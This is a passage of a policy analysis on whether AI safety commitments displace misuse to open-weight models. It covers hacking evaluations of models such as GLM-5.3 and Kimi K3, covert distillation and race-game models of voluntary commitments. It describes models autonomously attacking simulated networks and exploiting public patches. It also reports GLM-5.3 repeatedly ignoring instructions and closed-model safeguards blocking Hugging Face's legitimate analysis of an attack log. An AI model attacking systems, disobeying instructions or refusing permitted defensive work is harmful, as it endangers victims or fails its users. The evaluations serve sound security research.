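The strongest evidence that criminals rely on open-weight models comes from image generation. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People who make this material have a reason to avoid services that keep records.

The evidence on hacking is mixed. Check Point Research found criminals of every skill level trying to run models on their own machines. They consistently said they wanted to avoid moderation and bans and to keep their work private. But they were disappointed with the results and complained that the models made things up. They estimated the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training. One seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Most kept using commercial models and swapped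 advice on which companies were less strict.

Two documented cases fit this pattern. The developer of VoidLink, an advanced form of malware, wrote more than 88,000 lines of code in under a week with a paid programming tool from ByteDance, a Chinese company outside both White House commitments. The tool was a commercial service, not a downloaded model. Lawfare describes the other case, in which a hacker broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two closed models from signatories.

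Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, disagrees with Check Point Research. It says that in the first half of 2026 criminals gained the skill to run modified models on their own equipment and stopped needing to buy access on public forums. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Check Point Research covered only January and February. Both companies sell protection against hackers, but Check Point Research supports its account with forum posts in which criminals describe their own difficulties, so its account is more convincing for the months it covers.

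GLM-5.2 came out more than three months after those posts, so the complaint that local models don't work well may already be out of date. The complaint about cost holds up better, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on expensive data-centre chips, which few petty criminals own. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe predicts that illicit hosts will solve this problem by renting strong open models to them, much as others already sell stolen passwords.

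A weaker form of that trade already exists. Researchers for BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* read more than 7,400 posts on underground forums and Telegram channels. According to BI.ZONE's *Dark AI*, people offer open models modified for malicious use either free or for $6 to $990 a month. When the firm tested the most popular uncensored models, none could produce a working tool. Some wrote well-organised code with broken crucial parts that only an expert could repair. Lawfare likewise finds that open models speed up skilled attackers but can't yet run whole campaigns for them.

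The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The observation is only slightly reassuring. A model run on a private machine leaves no records with a provider, and investigators learned that AI had written VoidLink only because its developer left the planning documents exposed. A month is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace it.

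### Whether the commitments caused it

Even if fraudsters were proven to have switched to open-weight models, that would not show that a safety commitment caused the switch. AI companies have reasons to ban fraudsters that are unrelated to the White House or Seoul commitments, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity.

The harm from misuse of image models is real and happens largely on open models, but the commitments probably moved very little of it there. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in 2022, the year before the first White House commitments, so offenders could use open models before there were any commitments to avoid. No lawful service would have knowingly served them in any case.

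Criminals' own explanations come closer to showing a causal link. The forum users in Check Point Research's study wanted local models because of moderation and bans, so stricter rules on closed models seem to push people towards open ones. But these users were reacting to the rules as a whole, and nobody has worked out how much stricter the safety commitments made those rules.

Threat reports by AI companies can't settle the question either. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who used AI in late 2025 to speed up deception, malware development and research on their targets. A company can describe in detail what an account did before the ban, but it usually can't see what the owner does afterwards on another developer's model. If its reports show less misuse than the year before, the misusers may have stopped, moved to other models, or learned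 to hide better.

Many attackers also use several models at once. Transmit Security cites OpenAI's observation that threat activity is rarely confined to one platform or model. A criminal who uses Claude for one job and GLM for another hasn't necessarily moved from one to the other, so growing misuse of open models may add to misuse elsewhere rather than replace it.

The counterfactual is even harder to establish for Mythos. Anthropic limited access to it, so most criminals never had it and could not have switched from it to GLM-5.3. The fair comparison is with a world in which Anthropic sold Mythos to everyone in April. Attackers would then have had the ability five months sooner, and Z.ai would probably have released GLM-5.3 anyway, since it has been publishing GLM models since 2021. Z.ai did present GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos and its restricted access, so the restriction may have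 given GLM-5.3 a selling point, but this does not show that the restriction caused the release.

None of these reports follows a group of misusers from a ban to another developer's model.

### Defenders who switch

Closed models can refuse legitimate users as well as criminals. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried closed commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including stolen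 passwords, inside the company.

Hugging Face did not know at the time which model had powered the attack. The incident is a good example of a defender turning to open weights, but not of a criminal doing so, because The Next Web has since called it "OpenAI's breach". Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run before they need one.

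Providers have trouble telling attack from defence because the two look alike. Anthropic points out that security professionals routinely break into systems with the owner's permission, and that only the context separates their work from a crime. It said it expected to block such work on its Claude Fable 5 model until it could better restrict access to people it trusted. Vetted access would help, but stolen logins for vetted tiers are already on sale, and a hospital under attack can't wait for approval.

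Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can then fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) adds that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to cover every weakness, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the short-term advantage. Delangue is right that defenders benefit, but Papadatos has the better argument about timing, because most victims lack the expert staff and in-house servers that Hugging Face has.

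Restricted access can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Smaller teams without access had to use weaker models, and Z.ai argued for releasing GLM-5.3 on these grounds.

A defender who switches to an open model improves a commitment's total effect, since the switch undoes most of the harm from a safeguard that was never meant to stop them. Counting everyone who moves from closed models to open ones would therefore be misleading, because the count would combine these defenders with people who switch to commit crimes.

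### The numbers nobody has

To apply the leakage formula, *A*(1 − *L* × *r*), to AI misuse, researchers would need to know how much misuse a commitment prevents on signatories' models (*A*), the leakage rate (*L*), and the relative harm (*r*).

In an invented example, a new commitment leads signatories to block 1,000 fraud campaigns they would otherwise have missed. Of these, 300 later get through with jailbreaks or new accounts, 500 give up, and 200 resume on open-weight models. The commitment therefore prevents 700 campaigns on signatories' models (*A*), and *L* is 200 divided by 700, or about 0.29. If a campaign does half as much harm on an open-weight model as on a signatory's, because the open-weight model is weaker, the net reduction in harm is equivalent to 600 campaigns on signatories' models. If it does three times as much harm, because nobody interrupts it, the net reduction is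 equivalent to 100. If it does more than 3.5 times as much, the commitment increases total harm.

| Quantity | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Companies' counts of refusals and bans | How many of them the commitment caused, and how many users came back |
| *L* | Forum posts about local models; the trade in modified ones | The share of blocked misusers who resume elsewhere |
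| *r* | Tests of what models can do and what they refuse | The damage done by comparable crimes on each kind of model |

The evidence on *r* is the least bad. On CAISI's version of the test with Chrome's flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos. But CAISI had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary criminal would get less from GPT-5.5 than its score suggests, and perhaps less than from GLM-5.2. Test scores also don't measure harm. A scam email may do the same damage whichever model wrote it, while a small difference in ability could decide whether a difficult attack works.

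Even the total amount of AI-assisted crime is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues found well-documented cases of scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but limited systematic data on how common and severe they were.

A single value of *L* would hide large differences between attackers. Zhang proposes that developers describe possible attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Someone who has little of any of these may give up after a refusal or pay a few dollars for a poor substitute. A well-funded group can buy hardware, remove the safeguards and repair the model's broken code, so its *L* could be close to 1. Safeguards on closed models may therefore stop many amateurs but barely hinder well-funded groups, whose attacks would probably do the most damage.

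Better data could come from attackers' own computers. Investigators learned which models the hacker of the 14 companies had used from a copy of the hacker's working files. If police and security firms routinely recorded the models they found in such files, and AI companies matched those records with the accounts they had closed, researchers could begin to estimate how many banned users carry on elsewhere.

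## How capabilities reach outside developers, and how long the lead lasts

People who want to misuse AI gain little by leaving a closed model until an outside model can do the same job. For the hardest tasks, leakage therefore depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In 2026 the lag was a matter of months, whereas a lag of several years would give legislators time to write laws and software companies time to fix their products.

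### How progress travels

Outside developers can acquire new capabilities most easily through published research. A company that explains a training method in a paper saves its rivals many failed experiments, and even an unexplained success shows them what is worth trying. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept most of the method to itself. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, a model of the same kind, with its weights and a paper on its training that every other developer could use. Developers of open models still withhold some information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

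Engineers who change companies also take knowledge with them, including which ideas failed, which papers rarely record. Most such moves are legal, but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower needs only access to the stronger model, and can do this without a published paper or staff hired from the leading lab.

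Labs with similar chips and the same published research can also reach the same result independently. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 may be an example. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to artificial practice environments and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Z.ai reports that the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 (figures reproduced in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, 2026). Z.ai's account doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can use another company's model to write the practice tasks or grade the attempts.

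A signatory can keep a method secret or close a suspicious account, but it has no control over a rival's own experiments.

### The British study

The most detailed public estimate of the lead in hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, taking programs apart, attacking websites and cryptography. Of these, 18 needed only a general technical background, 25 suited someone with one to three years in security, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and 8 called for more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. For each open-weight model, the researchers then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar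 success rate and counted the months between the two releases.

They also tested whether models could carry out a complete attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Open-weight model | On the short tasks | On "The Last Ones" |
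|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag, which was more than seven months on the simulated network.

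The open models were also much cheaper at the developers' list prices. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only with steps that V4-Pro can occasionally complete. The institute rented the open models from other providers, so its list-price comparison is only a guide to real costs.

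The researchers did little to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The result for whole attacks comes from only a few simulated networks, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, favours the general explanation that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the wider gap on long attacks is consistent with his explanation.

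### Kimi K3

A few days later the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a newer model, Kimi K3. The Chinese lab Moonshot had released it on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The tests, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to taking over the target by running any code the attacker likes.

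| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken all the way to a takeover, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 was the best open-weight model that either UK AISI or CAISI had tested, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the network. It completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

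The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. As in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off.

### Why a short lag can be a wide gap

The British study measured the lag in months, while the Kimi K3 assessment measured the gap in test scores between K3 and the best models at the time. If K3 had the usual lag of 4 to 7 months, it should have matched closed models released between mid-December and mid-March. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. K3 would therefore be expected to fall well short of those two models even if the usual lag had held.

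The relation between lag and gap is easy to work out when ability grows at a steady rate. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *T* months, and open models are *L* months behind, then

closed models' task length ÷ open models' task length = 2^(*L*/*T*)

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the British institute estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and the April models exceeded even that pace. Based on the midpoints of the institute's two ranges, open models' lag behind closed models fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months in 2026. An 8-month lag at the old pace meant that closed models could handle tasks twice as long as open models could, while a 5.5-month lag at the new pace makes those tasks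 about 2.25 times as long. Open models can therefore fall further behind in ability even as the lag in months shrinks.

Mozilla applied the same reasoning to data from METR and found a general lag of about 4.4 months, with closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. It estimated that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open models would take the lead within about eleven months. That seems unlikely if open models' progress depends partly on closed ones, and small errors in either rate would change the date considerably.

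### Measurements since July

The institute had warned that its study couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the April jump. A partial answer came on 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. In the tests by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built complete Chrome exploits almost as often as Mythos did. By Z.ai's own figures, it was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them.

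GLM-5.3 was further behind on broader tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines hacking tests, and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which would make it less reliable for both attackers and defenders.

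On general ability the lag is somewhat shorter. Epoch AI once put it at three months on average, and its later estimate for the period since January 2026 is four. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day on which each major open model's weights came out and looked back to the first public closed model with an equal score. Several flagship models were two to six months behind:

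| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because nobody had published a better open model. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lab that has signed a safety commitment can therefore learn of a dangerous ability from its own tests well before the public lag begins.

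The apparent trend also depends on the choice of test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so it is a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set. The gap seems to have closed if every new model gets nearly full marks on an old test, but it looks very large on a test that only the newest closed models can pass.

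### How much distillation explains

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of requests and saves the answers. The developer then adjusts its own model's parameters to make those answers more likely. The answers can include worked reasoning and records of long tasks, which would be expensive to collect from human experts. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning.

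On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the agencies counted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges and called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Associated Press (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

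The agencies recognised distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, objected specifically to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of American companies' technology, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to support a case.

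China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the September accusations the next day. It had already answered similar charges about Kimi K3 in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In that statement, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. The two claims are compatible, but it would be odd to stress the second if the first settled the matter.

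There is good evidence that some distillation took place. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google later documented similar attempts on its Gemini models. These companies compete with the ones they accuse, but they can see their own traffic, and several reported the same pattern.

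How much distillation helped is much less certain. The American agencies describe it as central to the Chinese companies' work, while Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to its own further training. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling distillation part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

The dates and quantities fit the more modest view better. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions on which developers first train a large model, so distilled answers probably shaped the later stages of training. The accusations against Moonshot include training Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's count, Fable 5 came out around 9 June, only five weeks before K3, so its answers could have refined K3 but not supplied most of its ability. Small amounts of very good data can still make a large difference late in training,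 so distillation's role was limited but not necessarily minor.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much better on general tests than on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for hacking help, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of hacking. If this is right, the safeguards that signatories put on their models also keep some dangerous skills out of followers' training data. But GLM-5.3 closed most of the gap in exploit development a month after K3's weights were due, even though American companies had kept their filters. The filters may slow a follower only until it decides to train the skill itself.

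Kratsios argued in April that abilities gained through distillation may not last, because American companies are getting better at detecting and blocking it. Whether they succeed depends partly on the other resource that followers need.

### Chips

A developer with fewer chips can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many customers. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's figures (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Distillation partly makes up for a shortage of chips, because the follower benefits from computation already done on someone else's.

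American export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, but they may not have kept those chips from Moonshot. The Decoder reports that Kratsios accused the lab of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If stricter enforcement cut off such access, a lab would probably take longer to produce each new model.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were no further behind on release day. Suppose a lab's models are three months behind when released. If the lab releases one every six months, its lag grows to nine months just before the next release, and if it releases one every twelve months, the lag grows to fifteen.

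The lag for open models as a whole would grow less, because another developer may publish one in the meantime. Amazon's Ergo came out on 1 December, about six months behind the closed frontier, and export controls don't limit how many chips Amazon can buy at home. If every Chinese lab had stopped publishing this autumn, the overall lag would have been about six months instead of three. Chip limits on China can therefore lengthen the overall lag by some months, but not beyond the lag of American open-weight developers.

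### What a delay costs the leaders

Some safety promises require a company to hold back a model or stop training until its safeguards are ready. Critics usually object that trailing developers will use the delay to catch up. How far they catch up depends on how much of their progress comes from the leading labs.

Suppose that leaders and followers normally advance at the same speed, with the leaders *L* months ahead. Let θ (theta) be the share of the followers' progress that depends on the leaders' models, whether through distillation or through copying what evidently works. The rest, 1 − θ, comes from the followers' own efforts. If the leaders stop for *d* months, the dependent share of the followers' progress stops too, but their own work continues. They gain (1 − θ)*d* months, and the lead becomes

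new lead = *L* − (1 − θ)*d*

The same result holds when leaders slow down instead of stopping. If they work at a fraction *s* of normal speed for *m* months, they advance *sm* months, which puts them *d* = (1 − *s*)*m* months behind their old schedule. The followers advance θ*sm* + (1 − θ)*m* months, so the lead shrinks by (1 − θ)(1 − *s*)*m* months, or (1 − θ)*d*. Eight months at half speed therefore shrink the lead as much as a four-month stop.

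With a lead of 5.5 months, the midpoint of the British range, and a delay of four months:

| θ | Lead lost | Lead remaining | Delay that would use up the whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (followers are independent) | 4 months | 1.5 months | 5.5 months |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 3.5 months | 11 months |
| 1 (followers depend on leaders entirely) | none | 5.5 months | no delay would |

Nobody has measured θ. The American agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese strategy, which implies a high value, while the Chinese ministry denies this, which implies a low one. Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos, and its public models blocked most work on exploits, so followers had little chance to copy Mythos's exploits. Z.ai still came close to matching Mythos on one test within five months. For that skill, θ was probably well below 1, although the news that a model could do such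 things may have helped Z.ai. θ could easily be higher for skills that anyone can copy from a public model.

For short delays, the formula probably understates the loss. A follower that is 5.5 months behind can still learn from the leaders' latest models, and four months may not be enough to learn all it can from them. The dependent share of its progress would then continue during the delay as if θ were close to zero.

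The effect on the lead also depends on whether the leaders delay research or only releases. If they continue research and delay only the release, their private models advance by *d* months while the followers advance by (1 − θ)*d*, so the private lead grows by θ*d*. With θ at 0.5 and a four-month delay, it grows from 5.5 months to 7.5. But customers see only the public models, where the lead still shrinks to 3.5 months. A company that delays a release can therefore lose sales to followers even as its private lead grows.

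### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The clearest use of this time so far is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos in April. Just Security lists 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations. Anthropic also offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, and OpenAI set up a similar programme.

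These programmes help defenders find flaws, but a flaw stays dangerous until a fix reaches users, and publishing the fix can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's code before it sends them out in an update. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it. This worked against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October.

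Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. Ament and colleagues had spent more than $100,000 preparing the experiment, so a first attempt by a real attacker could cost far more than $1,000. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Still, the result means that a burst of repairs from a programme like Glasswing can briefly help attackers who have a good open model. The researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out, and releasing updates faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but GLM-5.3's attacks took less than a week.

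The time that defenders can actually use is roughly

usable time = lag + early warning − time to get access − time to deliver repairs

In a hypothetical example, the lag is 5.5 months and the developer warns defenders one month before announcing a model, so defenders have 6.5 months in total. They need two months to get access, and their repairs take three months to reach most users, which leaves 1.5 months for finding flaws.

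Safety commitments can change several of these terms. Signatories could test for dangerous abilities during training and pass on a warning as soon as they find one. They could agree in advance which hospitals, utilities and software projects will get early access, so that nobody spends the first weeks of the lag negotiating contracts. Google and Microsoft also make some of the world's most widely used software, so they can shorten the last step themselves. All signatories can lengthen the lag a little by guarding their weights and blocking covert distillation.

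Critics concentrate on access. Saxe objects that restrictions kept the best model from defenders just as attackers gained near-frontier open models. The objection is strongest for small organisations outside the early-access programmes, which may not start preparing until an open model comes out and attackers have it too. A commitment to give early access only to large partners would leave small organisations in that position.

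Five months would also be too short for some dangers. The British estimate covers only hacking, where a company can sometimes write and distribute a patch in days. If a closed model could help someone make a pathogen, defenders might need new vaccines, or DNA screening that covers the suppliers outside today's voluntary codes. Neither is likely to be ready before an open model catches up.

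## How outside competition changes what signatories promise

A company that holds back a model until its safeguards are ready may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Several leading developers' safety policies allow them to do less if their rivals do less, and in 2026 some of them began asking all the leading companies to slow down together. A competitive spillover is a change in how one group of developers behaves on safety, caused by competition from another group. Spillovers from outside developers are hard to isolate because signatories also compete with one another.

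### The race in numbers

*To regulate Or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race argument as a game. Two developers work through *W* steps towards a prize *B*, such as control of a market. Each step also earns a smaller benefit *b*, which they share in proportion to their speed. A careful developer spends *c* per step on safety and moves at speed 1. A careless one spends nothing on safety and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. If both finish together, they split the prize.

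The table gives each developer's average payoff per step when the chance of disaster is 60%. The other parameter values come from a follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021): *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100, *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* = 51 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
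| Careless | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) = 61 | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) = 30.8 |

A developer does better by being careless whatever its rival does. It gets 61 instead of 51 if the rival is careful, and 30.8 instead of 0.6 if the rival is careless. Yet if both are careless, each gets 30.8, less than the 51 each would get if both were careful.

This trap exists only for some levels of risk. When the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, *b* and *c* hardly matter. Two careful developers then do better than two careless ones if 1 > (1 − *p*)*s*, which is the same as

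*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Whether carefulness spreads is another matter. Developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more, and in a large population carefulness wins out if it earns more against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. A careful developer gets half the prize from a careful rival and nothing from a careless one. A careless developer beats a careful rival to the whole prize and shares it with a careless one, so it collects three halves, multiplied by (1 − *p*)*s*. Carefulness therefore spreads only if

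*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When *s* is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers would all be better off if everyone took care, but they end up careless. Above 78%, disaster is so likely that they choose to be careful on their own.

A long race is less dangerous because earnings along the way matter more than the prize for winning. Careful developers do well in a long race, and so do those that start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race, copying doesn't help much because the careless developer has usually won before anyone can respond. AI companies that expect the next few years to decide the market are in something like a short race.

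The model is seriously limited as a guide to policy because it measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff. It therefore counts carelessness as best for everybody even at a 30% chance of disaster. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which the developers share the damage, with similar results, but no version includes the public as a player. If the model also counted the damage to everyone else, carefulness would be better for society at much lower levels of risk.

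### When promises hold, and when some developers never sign

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified five things that make cooperation between AI companies more stable. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, if they gain a lot when everyone is careful, and if they lose a lot when nobody is. It also helps if, when one company is careful and its rival isn't, the careful company loses little and the rival gains little.

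The numbers in the table show why trust matters even when there are penalties. Suppose both developers promise to be careful, and a developer pays a fine of 15 if it cheats while its rival keeps its word. Cheating on a careful rival now earns 46 instead of 61, less than the 51 from keeping the promise. But keeping the promise still earns only 0.6 if the rival cheats, so each developer should keep its word only if it is at least 86% sure that the other will. A fine of 30 lowers that figure to about 60%.

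Han and colleagues included such promises in their 2021 model. Before a race, the two developers can agree to be careful. If one cheats, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow it down, though the other developer also slows itself by doing so. A developer may also refuse to sign, and then nobody can punish it for being careless.

This arrangement worked well at all levels of risk. At low risk, most common were developers that refused to sign and took risks, which was the best outcome by the model's measure. In the lower part of the trap, most developers signed, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risk, developers were mostly careful without signing. However, punishment had to do little harm to the punisher. When it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and cheated anyway. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation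 as one workable penalty.

The result seems encouraging for voluntary AI commitments, but it depends on how signatories treat developers that refuse to sign. In the model, a signatory that meets a refuser becomes careless too, and each gets a payoff of 30.8. Refusers start signing because they gain nothing by staying out and do worse than two signatories racing each other.

Real signatories can't follow that strategy exactly. Each race in the model is between two developers, but an AI company competes with signatories and outsiders at the same time and with the same AI system, so it can't be careful towards one group and careless towards the other. Refusers in the model also copy whoever earns more, whereas a real lab may never join if it answers to another government or if its business is publishing weights. If a single permanent outsider is enough to release signatories from their promises,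 no signatory will keep them.

A signatory could stay careful against a careless outsider if it had a big enough head start. The model has no head starts, but they are easy to add. If the outsider has *W* steps left and the signatory is *h* steps ahead, the signatory finishes first when

*h* > *W*(1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* at 1.5, the signatory needs to be ahead by a third of the remaining course. A company with a large lead can therefore keep a strict promise that would ruin a company in a close race, and some AI companies now write their promises with this in mind.

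### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its safety policy from December 2023, made no exception for what rivals did. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its safety commitments. If another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of ability. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's reason was that a reckless release raises the risk for everybody, so its own safeguards prevent less additional harm.

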